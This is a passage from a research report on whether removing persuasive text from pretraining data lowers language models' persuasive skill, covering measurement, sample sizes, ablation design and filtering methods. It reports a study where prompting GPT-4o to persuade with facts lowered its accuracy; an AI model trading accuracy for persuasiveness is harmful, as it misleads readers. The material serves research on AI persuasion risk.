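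They also found a curve that fits the data somewhat better than the logarithm and flattens sooner. On this curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and 30 trillion parameters would add only 1.25 points. Another curve, which fits slightly worse, allows a gain of up to 5 points. The rule of 2.9 points for every tenfold increase therefore describes the models the team tested fairly well, but it is a poor basis for predicting how persuasive much larger models would be.

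Later research has also turned from single messages to conversations, in which a model can answer objections and supply more facts on demand. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey updated to cover work up to October 2025, lists among the main influences on a model's persuasiveness its size, the prompt, tailoring to the reader, whether readers know that an AI wrote the text, and whether the format is a fixed message or a dialogue. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI persuaders moved opinions by up to 12.9 points in conversation. The issues, country and models differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap over 5.77 points to the format. The 2024 result also doesn't set a limit on what models could do after training aimed at persuasion, or in the kind of dialogue that a large 2025 study examined.

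A single-message test may thus miss part of what an assistant can do. It is still more practical for a base model, which can write a decent 200-word argument after training on 10,000 instruction examples but might not sustain a ten-turn debate. If a filtered model did worse on single messages, that wouldn't show whether it had also lost the ability to answer objections in conversation, which it might have learned from forums.

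### Attitude change, style ratings and model judges

Experiments on thousands of readers are slow and expensive. One cheaper measure is to ask people how persuasive a text sounds. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, built a dataset of 2,697 pairs, each consisting of a short text and a rewrite by a language model told to make the text either more or less persuasive. The texts came from news, clickbait, online arguments, charity appeals and American presidential debates.

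Three people with degrees in the arts or humanities compared each pair. They chose the text with more persuasive language and marked the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, which Pauli and colleagues turned into 1, 2 or 3 points, positive for one text and negative for the other. If two raters find the rewrite moderately more persuasive and the third finds it heavily so, the pair's score is 2.3, the average of 2, 2 and 3. Agreement between raters was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent for such a vague quality. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the scores, so that it could rate the output of new language models without human raters. They used it to show that Llama 3 changed the amount of persuasive language in a text depending on the character it was told to play, even when it was only asked to paraphrase the text.

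Pauli and colleagues say explicitly that they measure a style of writing, not whether anyone is persuaded. Advertisements are full of urgency, superlatives and direct appeals to the reader. If a filter removed them all from the pretraining data, the model would probably use fewer of these features, and its style score would drop. It might still change readers' minds just as much as before, especially if persuasion depends mostly on facts and relevance. A developer could then announce that the filter had sharply cut "persuasive language" even though the model's persuasive skill had not changed.

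Style ratings also seem least reliable for arguments, the kind of text that matters most. Raters' choices matched the models' instructions well when models had to tone persuasion down, but less well when they had to turn it up. In the latter case, the match was no better than chance for posts from a forum where users try to change each other's views, which were already arguments. Ordinary quality filters already remove most sales copy, so a further filter would mainly affect essays, editorials and forum arguments, where raters may struggle to see any difference in style.

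A language model can also act as the judge, either by picking the more persuasive of two texts or by simulating a reader and reporting how its opinion changed. This costs very little, and a developer can score thousands of messages overnight. But the judge learned what persuasive writing looks like from written text, so it is likely to reward the same features that mislead human raters of style. It may also be least reliable on the output of a model with an unusual training corpus, which is what a filter test needs it to score. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 only to score task completion, after checking it against people, and argue that persuasiveness itself can be measured reliably only through changes in real people's attitudes. Noels and colleagues similarly exclude studies that examine only the features of a text and not recipients' responses.

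Measuring attitude change also has weaknesses. Participants are paid to read to the end, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a text catches the attention of someone scrolling past, which is a large part of a copywriter's job. Filtering out advertising could destroy that ability without changing the results. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, although this should affect a filtered and an unfiltered model about equally. The choice of issue can strongly affect the results, so both models have to argue the same sides of the same issues. In the 2024 study, messages moved opinions on veterans' healthcare much more than on affirmative action. A developer who tested the filtered model on issues where opinions are hard to change and the unfiltered one on easier issues could make the filter appear to reduce persuasive skill even if it had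 no effect.

A sensible plan uses the cheap measures for preparation, for example to discard prompts that produce rubbish, and keeps attitude change for the verdict.

### How many readers a test needs

The verdict can be expensive, because people's opinions vary far more than a single message moves them. To compare a filtered with an unfiltered model, researchers show one group of readers messages from the first and another group messages from the second. The number of readers needed in each group is

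$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of readers' answers. The two $z$ values depend on how often the test may go wrong. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$ (the test's power).

If the standard deviation is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, detecting a difference of 3 points, about half the average effect in the 2024 study, takes $2 \times 7.85 \times 25^2 / 3^2$, or about 1,090, readers in each group. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 9,800. A filter that "reduces persuasion by 20 per cent" would lower the study's average effect of 5.77 points by about 1.15, and a test would need about 7,400 readers for each model to detect that drop. The test would also need a third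 group that read nothing, to measure the total effect from which the 20 per cent is calculated.

Messages from the same model vary in how persuasive they are, and the formula doesn't account for this. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, after adjusting for the issue and the model. If a developer tests only a few messages from each model, one model may score higher because its sample happened to be unusually persuasive, and adding readers won't correct this. The table includes this variation in the calculation.

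| Difference to detect | Readers per model if all messages were equally good | With 30 messages per model | With a new message for every reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 520 | 400 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 3,400 | 1,110 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | No number is enough | 2,500 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | No number is enough | 10,000 |

Each model in the 2024 study wrote 30 messages. That was enough because the conclusion about model size rested on a trend across 24 models. Thirty is too few for comparing two models directly, and there is no reason to stop there, since a model can write a new message for every reader at almost no cost.

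Researchers also need fewer readers if they ask for each reader's opinion both before and after the message. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, a plausible assumption for political issues, the number needed to detect a 3-point difference falls from 1,090 to about 390.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Each of the 14 smallest models in the 2024 study had about 350 readers, so on the assumptions above the study could reliably tell two of them apart only if they differed by more than 5 points. In the pilot that compared light tuning with Meta's chat version, each version had at most about 580 readers, enough to detect a difference of around 4 points. If a developer reports that a filter caused "no significant change" in persuasion, or that a filtered model has "no significant" persuasive effect, the number of readers and the confidence interval are more informative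 than the phrase. A very small difference would be hard to interpret even with enough readers. The models in the 2024 study varied by about 1 point around the trend for their size, so a 1-point gap between two models could have come from almost any difference in how their developers trained them.

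## How to find out whether persuasive text is the source of the skill

The most direct way to find out where persuasive skill comes from is an ablation, in which researchers train otherwise equal models with and without persuasive text and compare how well they persuade. Nobody seems to have published one. The evidence so far suggests that general competence explains much of the skill, but the models studied had probably been trained on a great deal of persuasive text.

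### What each account predicts

Suppose a developer trains three models of the same size. The full model learns from the whole corpus. The filtered model learns from the corpus without its persuasive text. The random-cut model learns from a corpus that has lost just as many tokens, picked at random. The developer gives all three the same light instruction tuning and measures how far their messages move readers' opinions. The loss caused by removing persuasive text in particular is

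$$C = E_{\text{random-cut}} - E_{\text{filtered}}$$

where $E$ is a model's persuasive effect. If the full model moves readers by 6.0 points and the filtered model by 4.6, the filter seems to have cost 1.4 points. But if the random-cut model scores 5.8, then 0.2 of that loss comes from having less text of any kind, and $C$ is 1.2.

The three candidate sources imply different values of $C$ and different results if the developer then trains the models specifically to persuade.

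| Main source of the skill | Filtered against random-cut model after light tuning | After further training aimed at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text | Filtered model persuades clearly less | Filtered model stays behind unless the new training supplies what it missed |
| General competence and knowledge | Both persuade about equally well | Both improve somewhat from a good start |
| Post-training | Both persuade poorly | Both improve a lot |

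Post-training seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a base version of GPT-3 wrote text that was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. Telling the other two explanations apart is harder and requires comparing models with the same general ability.

The choice of ability test can distort the answer. The task completion score from the 2024 study includes a point for arguing the assigned side. If opinion columns teach models to stick to one side, adjusting for task completion will remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to find. Matching the models on tasks that involve no persuasion, such as summarising a report, and separately recording how often each model argues the assigned side would be better.

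### The parts of a persuasive letter

Persuasive writing combines several abilities, and a model could learn most of them from other kinds of text. To write a letter in favour of a bypass, for example, a model has to make its sentences follow from one another and keep arguing for the road. It needs relevant facts, such as the number of lorries that pass the primary school each day. It should anticipate readers' fears, perhaps that the shops will lose passing trade. It also has to give the letter a rhetorical form, which might mean opening with a child waiting to cross the road and closing by asking readers to come to a meeting.

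Coherence is the easiest part to learn without persuasive text, because almost all competent prose is coherent. Facts about lorries and road safety appear in reports and news stories. Choosing the facts that help one side is harder to learn from an encyclopedia, which tends to give both sides. But court judgments and scientific papers also select evidence to support a conclusion, so a model can learn to argue for one side from them too. A model trained mostly on balanced descriptions might still drift into listing the drawbacks of the road.

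A model could learn to picture its reader from novels, advice columns and forums. This partly depends on keeping track of what someone else believes, which psychologists test with stories about a character who holds a false belief. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed this ability through the pretraining of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. None of the test stories appeared in that data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But its performance on false and true beliefs diverged during pretraining, which suggests that the ability is patchy. OLMo 2 also learned from web text, so we can't tell from this study whether advertisements helped.

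Rhetorical form is the best candidate for something that only persuasive text teaches, but a model can probably learn some of it from descriptions too. For example, a model trained on a marketing textbook that says advertisements should end with a call to action might follow that advice when asked to write one. Thousands of examples would presumably teach the pattern better than a description. The realistic question is how much worse a model persuades when it learns mostly from descriptions of persuasion.

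Examining the inside of a trained model does not show whether its persuasive skill came from persuasive text. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to detect whether a listener was being persuaded, the listener's personality and the persuader's rhetorical strategy. Blanking out words such as "No" strongly changed the persuasion probe's output, so that probe seems to rely partly on the listener's replies. A model can detect that someone has said no without being able to change their mind, and the probes don't show which documents it learned either ability from.

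### What the largest experiment found

The strongest evidence for general competence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by 2.9 points more in conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

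The team varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, on open models | 2.32 |
| The same method on commercial models | 0.63 |
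| Fine-tuning on successful persuasive conversations, on open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Personalisation to the participant | 0.43 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and prompting by up to 27 per cent. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the gap between them was larger than the 3.19 points the team predicts from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the newer version's post-training made it more persuasive.

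The reward model is easier to interpret because the researchers built it themselves. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. With replies selected this way, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

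These results measure gains from extra post-training, so they can't show how persuasive a model is straight after pretraining. Even the models labelled "Base" in the study's charts had some post-training, though none aimed at persuasion. The open ones had already been trained on general conversations (100,000 of them in the first experiment), and the commercial ones had been through their developers' full post-training.

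Telling models to use facts made them more persuasive than telling them to use psychological techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions. One told it to supply facts and evidence, and others told it to use storytelling, moral reframing (appealing to values the listener already holds) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences). The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.34 points, compared with 10.60 for facts and evidence. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Telling the model about the participant's views and background never added more than a point.

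The team also counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75 per cent among models with commercial post-training.

More persuasion often came with less accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate, but when researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were, against 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things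 up, it became less accurate and, if anything, slightly less persuasive.

In this study, then, information added a lot to persuasion, while an understanding of the reader and rhetorical technique, the parts that seemed most specific to persuasive text, added little or nothing. This favours the general competence account. A filter that removed a model's grasp of moral reframing would apparently not make it less persuasive to these participants.

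### Why this does not rule out persuasive text

The instructions in the study changed what the models tried to do but not what they had learned. Even with the basic instruction, a model writes like someone making a case, and it may have learned to do so from persuasive text. Training on advertisements and opinion columns could therefore account for a large part of the 8.34 points it achieves, and models given any of the other instructions would share that benefit.

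The comparison between larger and smaller models has the same weakness as the one in the 2024 study, since all of them had probably read plenty of persuasive text. Exposure to such text even grows with the 2025 study's measure of scale. Hackenburg and colleagues measure scale by the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. For the open models, their figures follow

$$F = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 32B come out almost level, at 720 and 768 in units of $10^{21}$ operations. But the Llama model read 15 trillion tokens and the Qwen model 4 trillion. If advertisements and commercial pages made up 15 per cent of both corpora, as they do in HPLT v2, the Llama model would have read 2.25 trillion tokens of them and the Qwen model 0.6 trillion. A more persuasive model further up the scale may be more competent, or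 it may have read more sales copy.

The claim counts can also be interpreted in more than one way, because models may learn which facts will trouble an opponent from people who argue. On the open models, the reward model raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The rate of 0.30 comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to reward models. If it does, about six-sevenths of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have selected replies that used better facts or presented them better.

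Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, and the models did not become significantly more persuasive. This does not show that persuasive examples teach little, because models already trained on billions of persuasive documents may have nothing left to learn from 9,000 more. The same examples might help a great deal if a model's pretraining data had been filtered to remove persuasive text.

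By contrast, the later paper *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on persuasive data increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations in a misaligned model, meaning one that departs from its developer's intended behaviour. The comparison included about 340 people, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.5, and the researchers did not preregister the study. Further training on preferences, or rankings of good and bad answers, added nothing, although it might seem closer to the reward model that worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues. The two studies used different models and data, so we shouldn't yet conclude that fine-tuning on persuasion either works or fails in general.

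### Models with unusual training data

Some developers have trained models on text that contains little persuasion, for reasons unrelated to this question. If such a model persuaded as well as an equally capable model trained on web text, persuasive text would look much less important. The 17 models that Hackenburg and colleagues used to study scale don't include such a pair, so this comparison can't be made with their data.

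A developer could compare a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, with one trained on FineWeb, the corpus from which those pages were selected. The filter used to select them removes most sales copy but raises the share of nonfiction writing such as editorials. The comparison would therefore show something about the effect of advertising but very little about the effect of political argument, since a model trained on FineWeb-Edu could persuade well because it had learned from the editorials.

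Synthetic textbooks, which language models write on a developer's instructions, can contain almost no advertisements or editorials. But the model that wrote them probably learned from the ordinary web. It may explain things as a copywriter would, by naming a problem before offering the answer, and a new model trained on the textbooks can pick up the habit. If the new model persuaded well, some of its skill might have come indirectly from persuasive text.

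Matching models on ability is hard here too. A small model trained on textbooks may answer exam questions as well as a web-trained model several times its size, yet write stiff letters. If researchers match the two on exam scores and find that the textbook model persuades less, the cause could be a lack of informal prose in its training data, persuasive or not. They would also need to match the models on ordinary writing, such as travel directions, complaint summaries and short stories, and fine-tune both on the same examples. Without these controls, a published persuasion score for a textbook-trained assistant is weak evidence, because the developer may have taught the assistant to persuade during post-training.

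### Tracing a skill back to documents

Instead of training new models, researchers can estimate which documents shaped an existing one. This is called data attribution, and one of the best-known methods uses influence functions. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the estimated effect of leaving out training item $i$ as

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\,q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

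Here $f$ is a number that describes the behaviour being studied, such as the probability the model gives to a certain sentence. The model's parameters are $\hat\theta$ after normal training and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ after training without item $i$, and $N$ is the number of training items. The vector $g_i$ describes how the loss on item $i$ changes with each parameter, and $q$ does the same for $f$. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves, and so how tightly the whole corpus constrains the parameters.

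For example, if a model has one parameter and $g_i$ is −3, raising the parameter would lower the loss on document $i$, so training on that document pushed the parameter up. If $H$ is 1.5 and the corpus has 1,000 documents, removing this one lowers the parameter by $3/(1.5\times1000)$, or 0.002. If $q$ is 2, $f$ falls by 0.004, so the document supported the behaviour slightly. Real models have billions of parameters, too many to compute $H^{-1}$ exactly, so researchers have to approximate it.

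Dai and colleagues used the method to study how models learn a grammatical pattern from sentences that don't contain it. They trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 patterns. For one kind of pattern, a model should prefer "The nurses who helped Anna blamed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". For each pattern, they set aside the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the pattern, picked the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, and trained new models without those 60,000.

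Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns and all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that supported a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. For the five patterns with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. This last result is less surprising given that plenty of direct evidence remained in the corpus.

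If models can learn persuasion from indirect examples, as they may learn grammar, a filter that removes every advertisement could leave behind much of what taught the model to persuade. For example, a manual that explains why a new valve is safer than the old one might teach half of a sales pitch. But persuasion is far more complicated than reflexive pronouns, and it isn't settled that models learn even grammar this way. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into training text and found that models learned from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

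Sindlinger and colleagues also list reasons to distrust influence scores. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models, and the usual mathematical fixes change what the scores estimate. Scores for individual documents can miss effects that appear only when many documents are removed together, as they would be if advertising were removed. To test the scores, the team removed all sentences with a chosen property from a corpus, retrained to see whether the property mattered, and checked whether influence functions picked out the right sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property.

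The quantity $f$ must be something a computer can calculate, and it must change smoothly with the model's parameters. The change in a reader's opinion meets neither condition, so a researcher studying persuasion would have to substitute something like the probability the model assigns to a persuasive letter. The method would then probably find other persuasive letters, because they share its vocabulary and style, even if the model had learned to change minds mostly from encyclopedias. This would seem to prove that persuasive text is the source of the skill, when the result actually came from the researcher's choice of $f$.

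Retraining avoids these difficulties, because researchers can remove any amount of text and test the new model on real readers. It also tests the kind of change a developer would make. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) stresses that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't carry over to another. It cites an attempt to reduce toxic language in which deleting the most influential 10 per cent of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Influence scores are still useful for finding text to remove in a retraining experiment, particularly text that nobody would have labelled persuasive.

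### Opinions are easier to trace than skill

There is good evidence that persuasive text in training data changes a model's opinions. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The sets were news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave each model standard English post-training and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

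After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that the scripting had an effect beyond the choice of topic. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles the model called China a democracy.

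This experiment measured the model's opinions and did not test whether its answers persuaded anyone. Commercial models show a similar lean, but the cause is less certain because their training data is secret. In an audit covering 38 countries, described in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, GPT-5.5 gave answers more favourable to those in power when researchers asked in the language of a country with less open media.

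A model's opinions can shift without further training. When Li and colleagues let models consult a country's state media while answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

Small amounts of advocacy in training data can also measurably shift a model's opinions. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned base models on sets of 100 short passages about animals, with the sets differing in one feature of style. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, confident claims and moral vocabulary strengthened the preference for answers that favour animal welfare, while hedging and concrete sensory detail weakened it. Research on human readers, by contrast, has found that absorption in a concrete story changes more attitudes than direct argument does. The styles that sway a model in training are therefore a poor guide to what will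 sway the people who read its output.

A model's opinions can still distort a test of its skill, because a model that leans one way may find arguments for that side more easily. Suppose a model trained on the full data moves readers by 5 points whichever side of an issue it argues, while one trained on filtered data moves them by 6 points for one side and 4 for the other. A test of only the weaker side would suggest that filtering had cut persuasion by a fifth, even though the average hadn't changed. A fair test has to make every model argue both sides of every issue equally often.

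### An experiment that would decide the matter

A convincing experiment would compare, in a realistic setting, models trained on the full corpus, a filtered corpus and a randomly cut corpus. If the full corpus had 200 billion tokens, about 60 billion might be persuasive, based on the 30 per cent suggested by the register counts. A filter might remove 54 billion of these and 12 billion other tokens by mistake. The random cut would then have to remove 66 billion tokens to match.

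| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Persuasive tokens among them (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 | 60 |
| Random-cut | 134 | 40 |
| Filtered | 134 | 6 |

The random-cut model keeps the original mix of text, so it also loses a third of its persuasive tokens, which makes the comparison slightly conservative. Researchers should also match the two cuts for document length, as Dai and colleagues did for sentences, and ideally for topic and quality. Waight and colleagues did similar matching when they paired news articles by topic and date. Without matching, the filtered model may differ because it was trained on fewer short and badly written pages.

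Each kind of model needs several training runs, because the random starting parameters and data order can affect the result. With five matched pairs, the probability that the filtered model does worse in every pair by chance is $1/2^5$, or about 3 per cent. With four pairs it is about 6 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Dai and colleagues also used five.

By the $6ND$ formula, training all fifteen 7-billion-parameter models would take about a seventh of the computing power used to train Llama 3 8B. Each model would be weaker than Llama 3 8B because it would be trained on far fewer tokens, so the researchers should first train one full model and check that it can persuade at all. If it can't, the experiment needs more tokens or a larger model.

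The researchers then remove persuasive answers from a light instruction-tuning set and train all 15 models on it. The models write a new message for every reader and argue both sides of the same issues. The test needs at least 10,000 readers for each kind of model, spread over its five runs, to detect a 1-point difference between filtered and random-cut models. Raters should check whether each message is coherent, accurate and on the right side, without knowing which model wrote it.

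Giving every model the same sheet of 20 facts about the issue, and allowing it to use only those, would help identify what the filtered models had lost. If the gap in persuasiveness between the filtered and random-cut models disappears, the filtered models mainly lacked facts or the ability to recall them. If the gap remains, they are worse at choosing facts or presenting them.

In the other, researchers add a reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built. It selects among replies the language model has written, so it helps only if some of them are persuasive. If the filtered models gain as much from it as the others, they can probably still produce persuasive replies but don't do so reliably. A much smaller gain would suggest that the filter had removed the ability more thoroughly.

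A large gap in persuasiveness at equal general ability would be strong evidence that persuasive text is a major source of the skill. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the filtered models would still have read 6 billion persuasive tokens, plus any persuasion the labels missed in forums, novels and news. To help interpret a small gap, researchers could also train models on corpora with a third or two-thirds of the persuasive text removed. If the models become steadily less persuasive as more of the text is removed, even an imperfect filter has some effect. If they stay equally persuasive at every level, either persuasive text matters little or the few billion remaining tokens are enough to teach the skill. Researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by training one more model on a corpus small enough to clean almost completely.

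## How to choose and detect the text to remove

Anyone who runs a filtering experiment, or sells a model as filtered, first has to decide what to remove: whole websites, topics, registers, manipulative passages or single tokens. Filtering by a list of websites takes little compute but removes a lot of text that isn't persuasive. Manipulative passages are closer to what worries people, but current detectors don't find them reliably, and human readers often disagree about which passages are manipulative.

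### Websites

The Latvian company Tilde tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of the pretraining data for TildeOpen, a base model with 30 billion parameters trained on text in 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe the attempt in *TildeOpen LLM*. As far as they know, nobody had done this before in training a language model.

Bergmanis and colleagues began by removing every page from websites on public blocklists and on lists of their own. The lists covered Russian state media under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked, which the researchers say they were legally obliged to leave out. The lists also covered the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's main aim seems to have been to get its articles into language models' training data, not to reach human readers.

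A blocklist suits a network like this because nearly everything on its sites is presumably propaganda, but it misses copies of the same articles on unlisted sites. Tilde's team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that remained after blocking.

Blocking by publisher also removes ordinary reporting, and Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) roughly measured how much in *When Agents Persuade*. They used QProp, a collection of 51,000 news articles that labels every article from a listed propaganda site as propaganda. They drew 250 articles from those sites and 250 from other publishers, and annotators judged each article by its content. They kept 481 articles on which two annotators agreed, and 346 of these were not propaganda. Only 250 articles came from the other publishers, so at least 96 of the 346 must have come from the propaganda sites. At least 38 per cent of the sampled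 articles from those sites were therefore not propaganda, and a filter that removed them all would have had a precision of at most 62 per cent.

### Topics

Tilde's team next sorted the remaining Russian documents by topic using latent Dirichlet allocation. Without needing predefined topics, this method finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each group as a topic. One group might contain "tank", "front" and "brigade", and another "flour", "oven" and "dough". A document that mostly uses words from the first group goes into the first cluster. The team formed 200 clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters.

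This step removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents, equivalent to ten average-sized clusters. After all the filtering, 77.5 billion tokens of Russian text remained, so this step probably removed around 4 billion tokens if the removed documents were of average length.

Bergmanis and colleagues filtered topics for propaganda only in Russian. They explain that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison and the law also suppresses dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. Web text on these subjects is therefore likely to give only the state's view. In the other languages of the corpus, they argue, writers can and do disagree.

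This is a sensible reason to distrust such text as a source of opinions, but the method ignores what a document says about its topic. A memoir by a Russian critic of the war shares much of its vocabulary with a propaganda article about the same battle, so the filter would probably have removed both. It might have kept an article claiming that sanctions have made Russia richer if that article was in a cluster about economics.

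The filter also left nearly all other kinds of persuasive text in place. Russian advertisements for face cream stayed in the corpus, as did sales copy, sermons and opinion columns in the other languages, which did not go through the topic filter. People can write persuasively about any subject, so a model trained on this corpus should persuade about as well as one trained on the unfiltered corpus, except perhaps on the removed topics, where it would have fewer facts to use.

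Nobody has measured whether the filter changed TildeOpen's opinions or its persuasive skill. The team tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions, translation and language errors, but not on political bias. They say computing costs ruled out meaningful ablations, so there is no version trained on the unfiltered Russian text for comparison. They warn that the model may still occasionally produce Russian propaganda, and that filtering Russian so heavily may have removed cultural nuances found in places such as forums.

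A smaller experiment could settle whether the removed text affects a model's political opinions. Researchers could continue pretraining two copies of a small model on Russian text, including the removed clusters for only one of them, and ask both the same political questions. Waight and colleagues used much the same design to study Chinese state media.

Developers who prefer to define topics in advance can train a classifier on labelled documents, but classifiers also make mistakes. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that a simple classifier sorted documents into 18 topics, such as law, religion and science, with 78 per cent accuracy.

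### Registers

Registers are a better match for persuasion because they reflect a text's purpose. A filter could remove the Opinion and Informational Persuasion registers, the latter of which also covers editorials. It would miss forum arguments and propaganda written as news, and it would wrongly remove delivery terms and purely factual reviews.

Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) present the classifier behind the HPLT register labels in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. Its best F1 score is 79 per cent, and performance levelled off there for every model and setting they tried. The score rose above 90 per cent only when they removed documents with uncertain labels, which suggests that most of the errors come from pages without a clear register. A developer filtering a real corpus still has to decide whether to keep those pages.

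People also find the same pages hard to label. Four paid coders labelled each text in the English collection, and at least three of them agreed on only 69 per cent of the texts. Trained annotators working in Finnish agreed on 80 per cent.

Pages that mix registers make up as much as a quarter of the web, and they are particularly hard to classify. Henriksson and colleagues found that the classifier's main difficulty was detecting that a page was mixed at all. A register filter will therefore often miss a sales pitch on a page of instructions.

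The classifier may miss a sales pitch that comes late in a document, because in most of the experiments it received only the first 512 tokens, and the median English document in the collection has about 800. It also learned from relatively few English advertisements, because the English texts came from Google searches, which return fewer commercial pages than the web archives that developers use for pretraining. Its accuracy on English sales copy could therefore differ from its average accuracy, and anyone using it as a filter should check this first.

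### Manipulative passages

Researchers have also built detectors for manipulative techniques within a text. They work from lists of around 20 techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling, appeals to fear, flag-waving (playing on national feeling) and doubt (questioning someone's credibility). Annotators mark the phrases that use each technique, and a model learns from these examples to find similar phrases in new text.

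Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (*ProBel*, 2026) trained a model to detect 23 persuasion techniques in English and Arabic. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (*Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media*, 2026) report the best English result on a widely used test that also covers 23 techniques. Jose and colleagues focused on six common techniques. The table shows how well their detectors did on English text.

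| What the detector has to find | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a news article is propaganda | 98% | Jose and colleagues |
| Whether a sentence contains a given technique (average of six) | 82% | Jose and colleagues |
| Whether a sentence contains any technique | 73.5% | Kmainasi and colleagues |
| Which of 23 techniques a paragraph contains | 40.6% | Meguellati and colleagues |
| The exact phrase, for six techniques | 30% | Jose and colleagues |
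| The phrase and its technique, out of 23 | 24% to 26% | Kmainasi and colleagues |

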